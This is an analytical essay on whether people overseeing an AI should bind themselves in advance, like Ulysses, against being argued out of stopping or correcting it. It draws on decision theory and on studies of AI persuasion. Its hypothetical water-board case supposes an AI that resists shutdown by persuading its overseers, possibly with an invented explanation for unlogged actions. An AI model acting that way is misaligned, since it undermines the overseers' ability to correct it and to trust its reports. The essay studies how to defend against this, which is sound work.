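# Precommitment and Ulysses contracts as protection against persuasion by an AI

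## What it means to bind a later decision

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to remove, delay or penalise options one would otherwise have later. Someone who leaves their money at home to avoid a shopping binge is precommitting, and so is a parliament whose rules require two readings of a bill. A Ulysses contract is a precommitment in which a person asks others to enforce a decision and ignore any later request for release. Economists began to model the underlying problem in the 1950s. Philosophers, lawyers and psychiatrists took it up later, mostly with appetite, addiction and recurrent mental illness in mind.

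People who oversee an AI may have a use for the same devices. An AI's principal is the person or body it acts for, with authority to correct or stop it. A countermand is a principal's order that stops, reverses or corrects what the AI is doing. A principal can decide in advance when to issue one. But an AI that converses can make its case before the order goes out. It may know more than the principal about what it did and why, and it may argue better than any human adviser. The principal may then drop the countermand, either because the AI was right or because it was merely persuasive. Binding the decision before hearing the argument guards against empty persuasion but risks ignoring a good reason. Most knowledge about such bindings comes from fields that don't involve AI, so applying it to AI is largely inference.

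### The scene in the *Odyssey*

The Ulysses contract is named after an episode in Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, whose hero, Odysseus, is called Ulysses in Latin. The details here follow A. T. Murray's 1919 translation. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have the crew tie him hand and foot to the mast. If he begs them to untie him, they must tie him with more rope.

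Circe lets Odysseus choose whether to listen to the Sirens, but he tells the crew that she ordered that he alone should hear their song. He does tell them the danger and the plan, because he says one or two people should not keep such knowledge to themselves. When the wind drops, he softens wax and seals the men's ears with it, and they tie him up and row.

The Sirens address Odysseus by name and offer him knowledge. They know everything that the Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on earth, and they promise that a man who listens "goes his way a wiser man". Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy, writing in the Dickinson College Commentaries in 2024, connect this offer with the restless curiosity that has already put Odysseus's crew in danger elsewhere in the poem. The Sirens have fitted their offer to him. Odysseus wants to stay, and because the crew cannot hear him,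 he signals with his eyebrows for release, but two of the men, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. Once the song is out of earshot, the crew take the wax out of their ears and untie him.

The plan therefore contains two kinds of restraint. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song, while the ropes let Odysseus hear it but keep him from acting on it. The plan also has enforcers whom the song cannot reach, and an end point. Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears knew that the song had stopped, and anyone who builds a real commitment of this kind has to settle how its enforcers will know when it ends. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks graduate students a harder question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the poem this is easy, because they heard the instructions and the reason for them beforehand, and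 both came from a goddess who knew the facts.

### Elster's condition

The political theorist Jon Elster turned the story into a definition. As Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, restates it, an agent commits herself when she acts at time 1 in such a way that her options at time 2 are a proper subset of the options she would have had without that act. Write *O*(bind) for what she can do at time 2 if she binds herself, and *O*(free) for what she can do if she does not. The condition is then

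*O*(bind) ⊊ *O*(free).

Odysseus can sail on or steer for the meadow if he stays free, so *O*(free) contains both options, while *O*(bind) contains only sailing on. Elster also requires that binding be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing at time 2 unaided. Odysseus could let himself be tied up, but he could not have listened to the Sirens unbound and kept his course.

Read strictly, the condition covers only removing an option. A fine for breaking a promise doesn't remove the option of breaking it, and neither does a week's delay once the week is over. Elster's later account is wider. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, the techniques of self-binding include attaching a penalty to an option, making it available only after a delay, and keeping oneself from knowing that it exists. The wider sense is the useful one for overseers,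 because they can rarely make a choice physically impossible.

On either reading, Elster does not count a mere decision as a precommitment. The agent must also do something that changes what she can do later. Verbeek finds this too strong, since people often carry out a plan simply because they made it. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Verbeek argues that a plan filters out options that conflict with it. Someone who has decided to attend a conference no longer considers going to a faculty meeting at the same hour, although nothing stops them from going. Such plans resist reconsideration, but only in the absence of new information. An AI's explanation of what it did is new information, or at least looks like it, so a plan that depends only on the principal's resolve is weakest when the principal hears that explanation.

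### From self-command to psychiatry

The practice is much older than the theory. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar found letters to his rival Pompey and burned them so that he could not become angry at the men who had written them. Spinoza thought kings follow Ulysses' example when they instruct their judges to enforce the law even against the king's own command.

Systematic work came in the second half of the twentieth century. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling credited Robert Strotz's 1955–56 paper on inconsistency in planning as a pioneering work, and drew on George Ainslie's 1975 study of impulse control and Elster's 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Schelling used the example of a hotel room to define the problem. A traveller who expects to want the late movie normally asks for a room with a television, since the later preference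 is the one that counts. Another traveller pays extra for a room where the set does not work, because he or she expects to want the movie just as much. Only the second traveller has a problem of self-command, which is a present wish to frustrate a wish one knows is coming. Schelling described such people as if they were rival selves taking turns in control.

Schelling's lecture also explained why the law gives little help to people who want to bind themselves. An American who checked into a weight-loss farm could not legally bind the management to keep him once he asked to leave. The person who receives a promise can always release the one who made it, so a promise to oneself has no legal force. Schelling imagined contracts in which the signer could not release the other party. He saw the epitome of the subject in a proposal that the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had just analysed. It would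 let patients authorise a psychiatrist to commit them to hospital during a future episode, even if they refused at the time.

Accounts differ on when psychiatry took up the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces its promotion to the 1970s, while *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) places the first discussions in the early 1980s. The proposals that later writers cite by name cluster around 1982. One of them is *The psychiatric will* (1982) by the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, which Gergel calls perhaps the earliest influential discussion in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* (2022). Szasz mainly wanted to help people avoid involuntary treatment, but he would also have let those who dread psychosis request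 it in advance.

Other early advocates were thinking of recurrent mania. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) reports their argument that a clinician who refused to make such an agreement would infringe the patient's liberty. Critics raised a legal objection just as early, asking on what ground a court ranks a person's earlier wishes above present ones. The self-binding directive grew out of this dispute. It is a document in which a person who is well asks for treatment during a later crisis, even if they then refuse it.

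### Temptation and persuasion

In nearly all of these cases, the person expects an appetite, a mood or an illness. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* lists passion, preference change and two kinds of time-inconsistency as reasons for self-binding. In time-inconsistency, a plan that looked best in advance no longer does when the time comes to act. The list does not separately include a change of belief that another party brings about by argument.

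A dieter who renounces cake in the morning and eats it at night has learned nothing about cake in between. The craving came as expected, and the dieter may admit this while eating the cake. A principal who listens to an AI, by contrast, may want exactly what they wanted before, such as a safe and reliable service, but change their mind about whether a countermand would serve that end. This feels like learning, and very often it is. A person who expects to learn something ordinarily wants their later, better-informed judgment to prevail.

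So binding against persuasion needs a justification that the dieter doesn't need. Verbeek supplies part of it with two examples. Mark, an eleven-year-old boy, finds girls repellent but can see from older boys that he will change his mind. He has no reason to bind himself, because he has no reason to think that his judgment at sixteen will be faulty. Verbeek's Ulysses, a commuter who must pass a bar full of friends on his way home, does have a reason. He expects to be fully rational at the door of the bar, but he doubts that his preferences there will reflect the merits of an evening at the bar and an evening at home as well as his preferences do now. By the same reasoning, a principal who expects the AI to change his or her mind also needs grounds to think that its argument would do so whether or not it was sound.

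Such grounds are harder to find here than in the standard cases. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, describes the traditional view of precommitment as a decision made in a cool state to prevent decisions made in a heated one. But a principal reading an AI's explanation may be calm. Gergel and Owen describe a man with bipolar disorder who, after about twenty hospital admissions, could list his own warning signs, including fast speech and talk of philosophical questions. A principal persuaded by an AI may show no such signs, and may be meeting the argument for the first time.

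Schelling described a similar difficulty. A man makes a friend promise to let him die in certain circumstances and to ignore any later request to the contrary. When those circumstances arrive, the man pleads persuasively to live, claiming that his earlier self "couldn't know what I know now". That claim may be true, but anyone who wants to escape a commitment can make it. An AI under threat of shutdown could make it on the principal's behalf and offer evidence for it.

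Homer's Sirens offer wisdom, which makes them more like a persuasive AI than like an ordinary temptation such as dessert. But the parallel fails at another point. Circe had warned Odysseus that landing meant death, so whether the song was true didn't affect what he should do. An AI's principal has no such warning to rely on, and the AI's account may be both true and decisive. The doctoral dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), which defends the psychiatric version, also concedes that modern contracts differ from the original in ways that require further justification.

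Writers on AI have already used the Ulysses story for a related purpose. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, holds that an AI system should accept legitimate revisions of its values but need not honour a request from someone whom the environment has "predictably captured". That binding protects the AI's values from a bad reviser, whereas the binding considered here would protect a human decision from the AI. The hard part is telling a captured overseer from a well-informed one, a distinction that the word "captured" takes for granted.

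### An invented case: the water board

Suppose a five-member board oversees an AI that runs a regional water network. In January the board resolves to switch the network to manual control if an audit finds actions the AI did not log. In June an audit finds some, and the AI asks to explain them. This case has some of the parts a working commitment needs. The board is the principal, and the switch to manual control is the countermand. The audit finding is the trigger, the observable event that brings the commitment into force.

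The board has named no enforcer, a person, body or mechanism that would hold it to the resolution, and no procedure for release, by which it could properly lift or amend the commitment. By Elster's condition it has not precommitted at all, because in June it still has every option it would have had without the January vote. It can hear the AI out, find the explanation convincing and rescind the resolution that afternoon. The explanation might be true. If a failed sensor did interrupt the log during an emergency repair, the switch would be a mistake, and five people running pumps by hand might do real damage. But the AI might also have invented the story because it would persuade the board.

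To do more than pass a resolution, the board would have had to decide in January whether to bind itself at all. That decision depends on how much weight an argument it has not yet heard is likely to deserve, which in turn depends on how far conversation with an AI changes people's minds, and for how long. The board would then have to choose what to restrict. It could refuse to hear the AI, hear it without power to act, hand the decision to someone else, or let the AI speak but make any reversal wait for a fixed period. It would need wording that identifies an unlogged action without dispute in June, and an enforcer whom the AI cannot persuade either. If all five members then object to the switch, someone has to judge whether their present dissent outweighs the consent they gave in January. Members may have left by then, and their successors never agreed to anything, so the board also needs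 a way to amend the commitment that the AI cannot simply persuade members to use as an exit. Even if the board gets all of this right, the commitment protects only one decision, and only when the trigger is one the board anticipated.

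## Deciding whether to bind: what an unheard argument is worth

In January the water board has to decide whether it will let the AI's explanation count in June, and there is a strong presumption in favour of listening. Hearing the AI out takes perhaps an hour. The members can disregard a worthless explanation and switch to manual control as planned, while a good one would save them from a damaging mistake. A board that binds itself against the explanation seems to be giving up this benefit to stay ignorant. Decision theorists have proved that an ideally rational person never gains by doing that, so anyone arguing for binding has to show where the proof stops applying to real listeners.

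### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, in a three-page note answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle. A bettor can work out the chance that a horse called Eclipse will win from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact together with many others. Each figure is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected utility at least as high as acting on less, where expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms found among Ramsey's papers in 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument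 in 1931.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates the idea with another race. Horses A and B are equally likely to win. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and costs $2 if it loses, so each bet loses 50 cents on average and it is better not to bet. Now suppose the bettor can first read an accurate weather forecast. A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and B has the same chance in sunshine. Whatever the forecast, one of the bets is now worth 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25 on average. Reading the forecast before choosing therefore raises the expected value of the choice from zero to 25 cents.

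The general proof is almost as short in the version that Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives before criticising it. Let *a* stand for any of the available acts and *E*ₖ for any of the things one might learn, exactly one of which will turn out to be the case. *U*(*a* | *E*ₖ) is the expected utility of the act given that piece of evidence. Someone who decides now has to pick one act to cover every case:

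*V*(now) = maxₐ Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) *U*(*a* | *E*ₖ)

Someone who learns first can pick the best act for each case:

*V*(learn) = Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) maxₐ *U*(*a* | *E*ₖ)

Every term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term for any single act, so *V*(learn) can't be smaller than *V*(now). The two are equal only if some act is best whatever one learns.

The water board's evidence would be that the AI said a sensor failed, not that a sensor failed. The board can be certain that the AI said this even if the sensor was working. Neth draws the same distinction for a charming stranger who offers a tip at the racetrack. A dishonest AI is therefore no counterexample to the theorem. If the board knows how often the AI would make this claim falsely, it can give the claim the weight it deserves, and if that weight is zero, its decision won't change.

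The proof requires that the evidence be free, meaning that learning it leaves the available acts and their payoffs unchanged. This condition fails in one of Schwarz's cases, where a reader who looks up the villain of a crime novel spoils the book and ends up preferring a biography. The proof also requires the person to have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, and few boards could put an exact figure on their suspicions.

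Another of Schwarz's cases is closer to the situation with an AI. A predictor has put money in one of two boxes according to whether she expected you to look out of the window. Looking tells you what she probably predicted and changes which box you take, and on one standard theory of choice you do better not to look. An AI may also be able to predict its overseers. If it expects the board to accept a good story about missing logs, it may take less care over the logs. If it knows the board will refuse to listen, it might take more. This possible benefit of binding is an inference from the structure of the problem, and it depends on the AI adjusting its conduct to what it expects the board to do.

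### An informant with an interest

Good's theorem covers evidence that nobody has chosen, but the AI chooses what to tell the board, and if it wants to keep running it will choose with that in mind. Economists have asked whether listeners in this position do better by fixing in advance how they will respond. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) studied a listener who must accept or reject a request from someone who always wants acceptance, which is close to the board's choice between leaving the AI running and stopping it. They found that the listener can get the result of the best possible rule without committing to it, because the same result arises in an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

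In *Evidence Games* (2015), Hart, Kremer and Perry proved a stronger result for a listener who chooses an amount. Their example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't forge it. Those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, and the dean can't tell them apart from those who have none, so he pays everyone who shows nothing their average value, 50.

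The dean could not do better by announcing a salary policy beforehand, because the best policy is the one the dean would have followed anyway. To get the professors with bad news to reveal it, the dean would have to pay them more for revealing it than for staying silent. They would then earn more than colleagues who are worth twice as much, and the dean would be further from the right salaries than before. A vow to ignore all evidence would also do worse, since it means paying everyone 60. The example measures errors by their square, which makes the expected loss 450 under that vow and 150 when the dean listens.

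The result assumes that the informant can withhold evidence but not fabricate it, and wants the same thing whatever the evidence is. It also assumes that the listener has a single best response to any mixture of cases and does worse the further the response strays from it. Finally, it assumes that the informant slightly prefers telling the whole truth, and so conceals evidence only when there is something to gain. *Evidence Games* (2017), the version in the *American Economic Review*, reports the same equivalence between the two settings.

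Commitment becomes useful when Hart and colleagues relax the condition on what the informant wants. Suppose half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have bad news, are worth 30 and would like a salary near 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, nobody reveals anything and the dean pays everyone 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, the professors with bad news prefer to reveal it. The dean's salary offers are then off by 15 for half the professors instead of all of them. But the policy works only if the dean really pays 75 to people whose silence has shown that they are worth 60.

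In the water board's case, the model applies to an AI that can withhold a maintenance record but can't forge one. The board doesn't need to bind itself against such an AI. It can ask for the record and, if none appears, infer that the record wouldn't support the AI's case. Hart and colleagues make the same point about criminal trials, where they think courts should be free to draw inferences from a defendant's silence. The model fits less well if the AI offers only a plausible account that nobody can check. It also doesn't cover a listener who makes mistakes, since the dean always draws exactly the conclusion that the evidence supports.

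### Resolving now to ignore what comes later

A board that felt sure unlogged actions were a sign of trouble might refuse to weigh the AI's defence at all, reasoning that anything it offered must be misleading. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this line of thought in a 1972 talk, published in 2011, and *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out its steps. Suppose you know some claim *p*. If *p* is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion. You can work this out, so you know that all evidence against *p* is misleading. You want above all to avoid losing a true belief, and you know that accepting such evidence would make you lose one. When you know an action would bring about what you most want to avoid, you should resolve now not to take it. So you should resolve now not to let any evidence against *p* influence you. Each step looks harmless,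 but together they seem to justify a closed mind about everything you know.

Gilbert Harman, who introduced the puzzle to the literature in 1973, also gave the usual reply. Once strong evidence against *p* arrives, you no longer know *p*, so you no longer know that the evidence is misleading and have no right to dismiss it. But this explains only why you shouldn't ignore the evidence once you have it. Salow notes in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (2024) that it doesn't explain why you shouldn't take precautions while you still know *p*, by swallowing a pill that fixes the belief or by avoiding anyone who disagrees. Harman's reply therefore doesn't address the Ulysses case, and Kripke himself stressed that he meant a resolution made in advance.

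A more common answer today is that almost everything we know has some chance of being false. The small chance of correcting an error can then outweigh the larger chance of being misled, and Good's theorem supports listening. Salow looks for a reply that doesn't need probabilities. If you may keep all your beliefs whenever you learn something consistent with them, then nothing you think you might learn can overturn what you believe, and there is no threatening evidence to avoid. Otherwise, the dogmatist has to rely on the rule that you should take a precaution whenever it can do no harm and might help. Salow replaces this with a stricter rule, under which you should take the precaution only if, supposing it makes a difference at all, you believe it would help. Avoiding a book makes a difference only if the book contains strong evidence against *p*, and on that supposition you can no longer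 take *p* for granted.

*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the conclusion instead. If you know *p* and care only about holding true beliefs, there may be nothing wrong with ignoring the evidence against it. The paper compares this to a gravely ill woman with a cure in front of her. In one sense she should drink it, even if she has no idea what is in the cup. In the same sense, a board whose decision is correct should ignore the AI, but this is of little use if the board can't tell whether its decision is correct.

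None of this helps a board that is only 90% sure that an unlogged action calls for a switch to manual control. The board doesn't know that switching is right, so Kripke's argument doesn't apply, and it would be dogmatic to dismiss every possible explanation as a lie in advance. But Salow adds in a note that the whole discussion assumes you will handle the new evidence rationally. If you doubt that you will, avoiding the evidence need not be dogmatic.

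### Listeners who doubt themselves

Good's proof has the same gap, and Neth shows how much it matters. The proof assumes that you will conditionalise and that you are certain you will. To conditionalise is to give each claim, after learning something, the probability you previously gave it supposing that what you have now learned were true. A perfectly rational person can lack certainty that they will conditionalise, because whether someone will reason well next June is a question of fact, and plenty of evidence shows that people often don't.

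In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased. She can choose to see the first toss before she decides. If it lands heads, she should think the second toss has a two-thirds chance of landing heads, and place a modest bet worth a third of a dollar on average. But she suspects that she might overreact to the first toss and place a reckless bet, which she now expects would lose $2 on average. Let ε be the chance that she overreacts. Looking first is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, while deciding without looking is worth nothing, so she does better not to look if ε is above one in seven. This holds even if Ann has never overreacted before, as long as her doubt about herself is reasonable.

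Neth compares her with Odysseus and applies the idea to everyday cases, such as teachers who mark papers without seeing the names and investors who avoid checking their shares every day. The case closest to that of an AI is refusing to talk to a manipulative person. Even if everything they say is true, you may suspect that you won't give the right weight to facts chosen to influence you.

But can a rational person expect to be wrongly persuaded? The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a principle in 1984 that seems to rule it out. He called it Reflection. Write *P* for your present probabilities and *p*ₜ for those you will have at a later time *t*. The principle is then

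*P*(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

The reflection principle requires that, supposing you will be 80% sure tomorrow morning that it will rain, you be 80% sure of it now. Someone who satisfies this principle can't think that the AI will probably persuade them and will probably be wrong, yet that is the thought behind any attempt to bind oneself against persuasion.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, supports the principle with the example of a weather forecaster. At six in the evening the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, although by his own procedures every possible overnight reading would bring the figure below 20% by morning. His method is faulty, and he should want to repair it. The general rule is that a present opinion must fall within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to hold. Anyone who is sure to update by conditionalising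 satisfies this rule.

Ulysses looks like a counterexample to van Fraassen's principle. He thinks steering for the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects that once he hears the song, he will think doing so would bring peace and happiness. Foley (2001), in *Future Opinion and Current Opinion*, calls such cases epistemic Ulysses problems. Van Fraassen's critics supplied others, including a man who is sure that ten drinks will make him overconfident and a person whose drink contains a psychedelic drug. The critic David Christensen wrote that obeying the principle would sometimes be "downright stupid". Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting it to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable.

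Van Fraassen declined the restriction and defended the principle with a dilemma. In some future states, a person will have no opinion for the principle to apply to, because he will only be talking in his sleep or repeating what a hypnotist has planted. In every other case he is still in charge of what he comes to believe, and a question about his future beliefs is partly a question about his integrity. If someone asks whether you will steal from the departmental cookie fund, you say no rather than estimate the odds. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and who knows that his own diet will be deficient in this way for the next five years. Asked whether he will become a materialist, the scientist should answer that, now that he has been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. Similarly, people who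 predict rain from the ache of their chilblains wait for a stronger ache when the condition worsens.

For the water board, this amounts to advice to recalibrate. The members have been warned that the AI is persuasive, so they should treat their own conviction as the chilblain sufferer treats the ache, as a reading that needs correcting. If they can do that, they don't need to bind themselves. If the AI could destroy their ability to do it, van Fraassen would no longer count what they said as their opinion, and nobody would have reason to defer to it. The dilemma is least convincing between these extremes, where van Fraassen himself places fear, fatigue, alcohol and the song of the Sirens. A calm board may be capable of forming opinions and still correct too little. Van Fraassen grants that people can foresee their own irrationality, and thinks it worth asking what advice they could give themselves,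 supposing they will fall short. Precommitment is natural advice for that case, though he does not discuss it in those terms.

### The board's threshold

The amount of self-doubt that would justify binding depends on the stakes, and the board can calculate it in January. Let *p* be the probability that stopping is right, judged after the audit has found unlogged actions but before the AI has spoken. Let *L* be the loss if the AI talks the board out of stopping when it should stop, and *C* the loss if the board stops when it should not. The AI convinces the board not to stop with probability *h* when stopping is wrong and *s* when stopping is right.

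A board that binds itself always stops, so it loses only when stopping is wrong, and its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. A board that listens and acts on its conviction can go wrong by giving in when it should have stopped, or by holding out against a true explanation. Its expected loss is

*psL* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*C*

Binding has the lower expected loss when

*s* > (1 − *p*)*hC* / (*pL*)

If the AI is very good at explaining itself when it is right, so that *h* is 95%, the threshold varies widely with the other figures.

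| Chance that stopping is right | Losses | Binding is better if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | *L* = 100, *C* = 10 | 1.1% |
| 90% | *L* = *C* | 10.6% |
| 50% | *L* = *C* | 95% |
| 90% | *L* = 10, *C* = 100 | never |

With the figures in the top row, the board's average loss from binding is 1 unit. If the AI could wrongly convince it just one time in fifty, its average loss from listening would be 1.85 units. Even a slight susceptibility to bad arguments therefore justifies binding when the board is already fairly sure that stopping is right and wrongly abandoning a stop does ten times as much harm as stopping needlessly. When the board has no idea whether stopping is right and the losses are equal, it should bind only if the AI is more convincing when it deserves to be stopped than when it doesn't. In the bottom row, running the pumps by hand does so much damage that the formula gives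 a threshold above 100%, so no degree of gullibility would justify binding.

The calculation leaves out the resources a hearing would use and any effect of binding on how the AI behaves beforehand, and it assumes that the binding holds. It is also sensitive to *p*, which the board has to estimate. If the board thinks stopping is 90% likely to be right but the true figure is 50%, the threshold in the top row should have been 9.5%. January's board can be overconfident too, and it would then bind itself when it ought to listen.

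### A discount the board could apply for itself

The formula compares binding with a particular kind of listener, one who does whatever seems right once the AI has finished. A better listener would ask how much the fact of having been convinced is worth as evidence. Take *p* as 90% and *h* as 95% again, and suppose that the AI can convince the board half the time when stopping is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that stopping is wrong, given that the AI has convinced the board, is

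(1 − *p*)*h* / ((1 − *p*)*h* + *ps*) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.45) ≈ 17%

Before the hearing, the board put the probability that carrying on was safe at 10%. After the discount, an explanation that convinced all five members should raise it only to about 17%. If wrongly carrying on loses 100 and wrongly stopping loses 10, the expected loss is about 83 from carrying on and less than 2 from stopping. A board that applied the discount would therefore switch to manual control.

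Such a board would gain nothing by binding itself. The condition for binding, *psL* > (1 − *p*)*hC*, is also the condition under which a listener who discounts correctly would still stop after the AI had convinced them. This listener therefore does what the bound board does whenever the formula favours binding, and is otherwise free to act on the explanation. This is a case of Good's theorem with only two possible results.

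The discounting listener can also do better than the bound one, because some explanations deserve more weight than others. Suppose the AI points to a repair record that it could produce in 80% of the cases where stopping is wrong, but in only 0.5% of those where stopping is right. The chance that stopping is wrong rises from 10% to about 95%. Even if the loss is 100 for wrongly leaving the AI running and only 10 for wrongly stopping it, the board should leave it running, but a board that had vowed to ignore every explanation would switch it off.

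The reason to bind, then, is that the board expects not to apply the discount. Members whom the AI has convinced may feel 95% sure, rather than 17% sure, that stopping is wrong. In January they can see that this confidence would be far too high, so their present probabilities rightly violate the conditional form of Reflection. They need only expect to overweight what they hear by enough to cross the threshold. They can expect this without believing that the AI is lying, and even though they will know more in June than in January.

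That expectation is plausible. Neth cites base-rate neglect, the well-documented tendency to let the vivid details of a case outweigh how common something is. An explanation of a failed sensor consists of such details, whereas the discount comes from how the AI would perform over many hearings. The AI could also argue that the discount doesn't apply because this case is unlike the others, and the board would have to discount that argument too. Even if the members wrote down the 17% in January and read it out in June, they would still have to believe it over an explanation they all found convincing.

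The board can't find *s* by introspection either. Being convinced by a false account feels much like being convinced by a true one, so members can't look back on past conversations with the AI and count the times it misled them. The board has to estimate *s* from cases in which somebody else knows the right answer, such as experiments that measure how often AI conversation changes people's minds, or rehearsals in which the board hears explanations that its auditors know to be false.

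## Estimating the risk: how far AI conversation moves people, and for how long

The board wants to know *s*, the chance that the AI will talk it out of a stop that should go ahead. No experiment has measured this for any overseer. Most research on AI persuasion measures how far a conversation shifts ordinary people's political opinions, and how much of the shift remains later. A smaller group of experiments comes closer to measuring *s* by using questions with known answers, which lets researchers distinguish people the AI corrected from people it fooled.

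### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference from this control group, in points on the scale.

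The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to champion debaters.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had several advantages. Four were world champions, and the debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in that second experiment alone, while the other rows pool several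 experiments. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points on the stricter comparison. The gap narrowed after coaching, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater's estimated effect was reliably above the AI's average.

Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. This is the result closest to a reversed decision. It suggests that board members would underestimate an AI, even if years of consultants' presentations have given them a fair idea of how far a good speaker can move them.

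### Why the AI won

The AI wrote replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version that wrote messages of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. This version no longer beat the coached debaters, but it matched them (an estimated difference of 0.0 points), even though they were some of the best in the world and had trained specifically for the task.

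The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

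An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had similar findings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one percentage point. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

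An AI explaining a gap in the water network's log could cite many facts, such as sensor readings, valve positions and repair times, and it might be the only convenient source for many of them. If making more claims makes an AI more persuasive, five members could find the explanation convincing before checking any of it. This is an inference from political conversations, where listeners had at least some knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's claims.

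### What remains months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings. Five to ten months had passed, with a median of ten. The AI's effect in these conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. However, the AI's remaining lead held up when they checked for bias from people who did not return.

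More of the effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift one month after talking to GPT-4o. The two projects used different models and issues, so their figures can't be combined into a single decay curve, but together they suggest that a large part of the change fades within weeks and a small part can last most of a year.

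Some changes may fade more slowly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each participant then had eight five-minute conversations with chatbots, four about the act they had just judged and four about harmless topics such as pets. The chatbot that discussed morality argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later stood at 6.8. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than the one that discussed harmless topics.

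Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect persisted and even grew, but only 47 people completed the follow-up, and the design makes the growth hard to interpret. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The supplementary analysis found that ratings also fell after two weeks for acts that participants had rated above the midpoint but never discussed. The evidence for the immediate change is stronger, because the ratings of those undiscussed acts had not yet moved.

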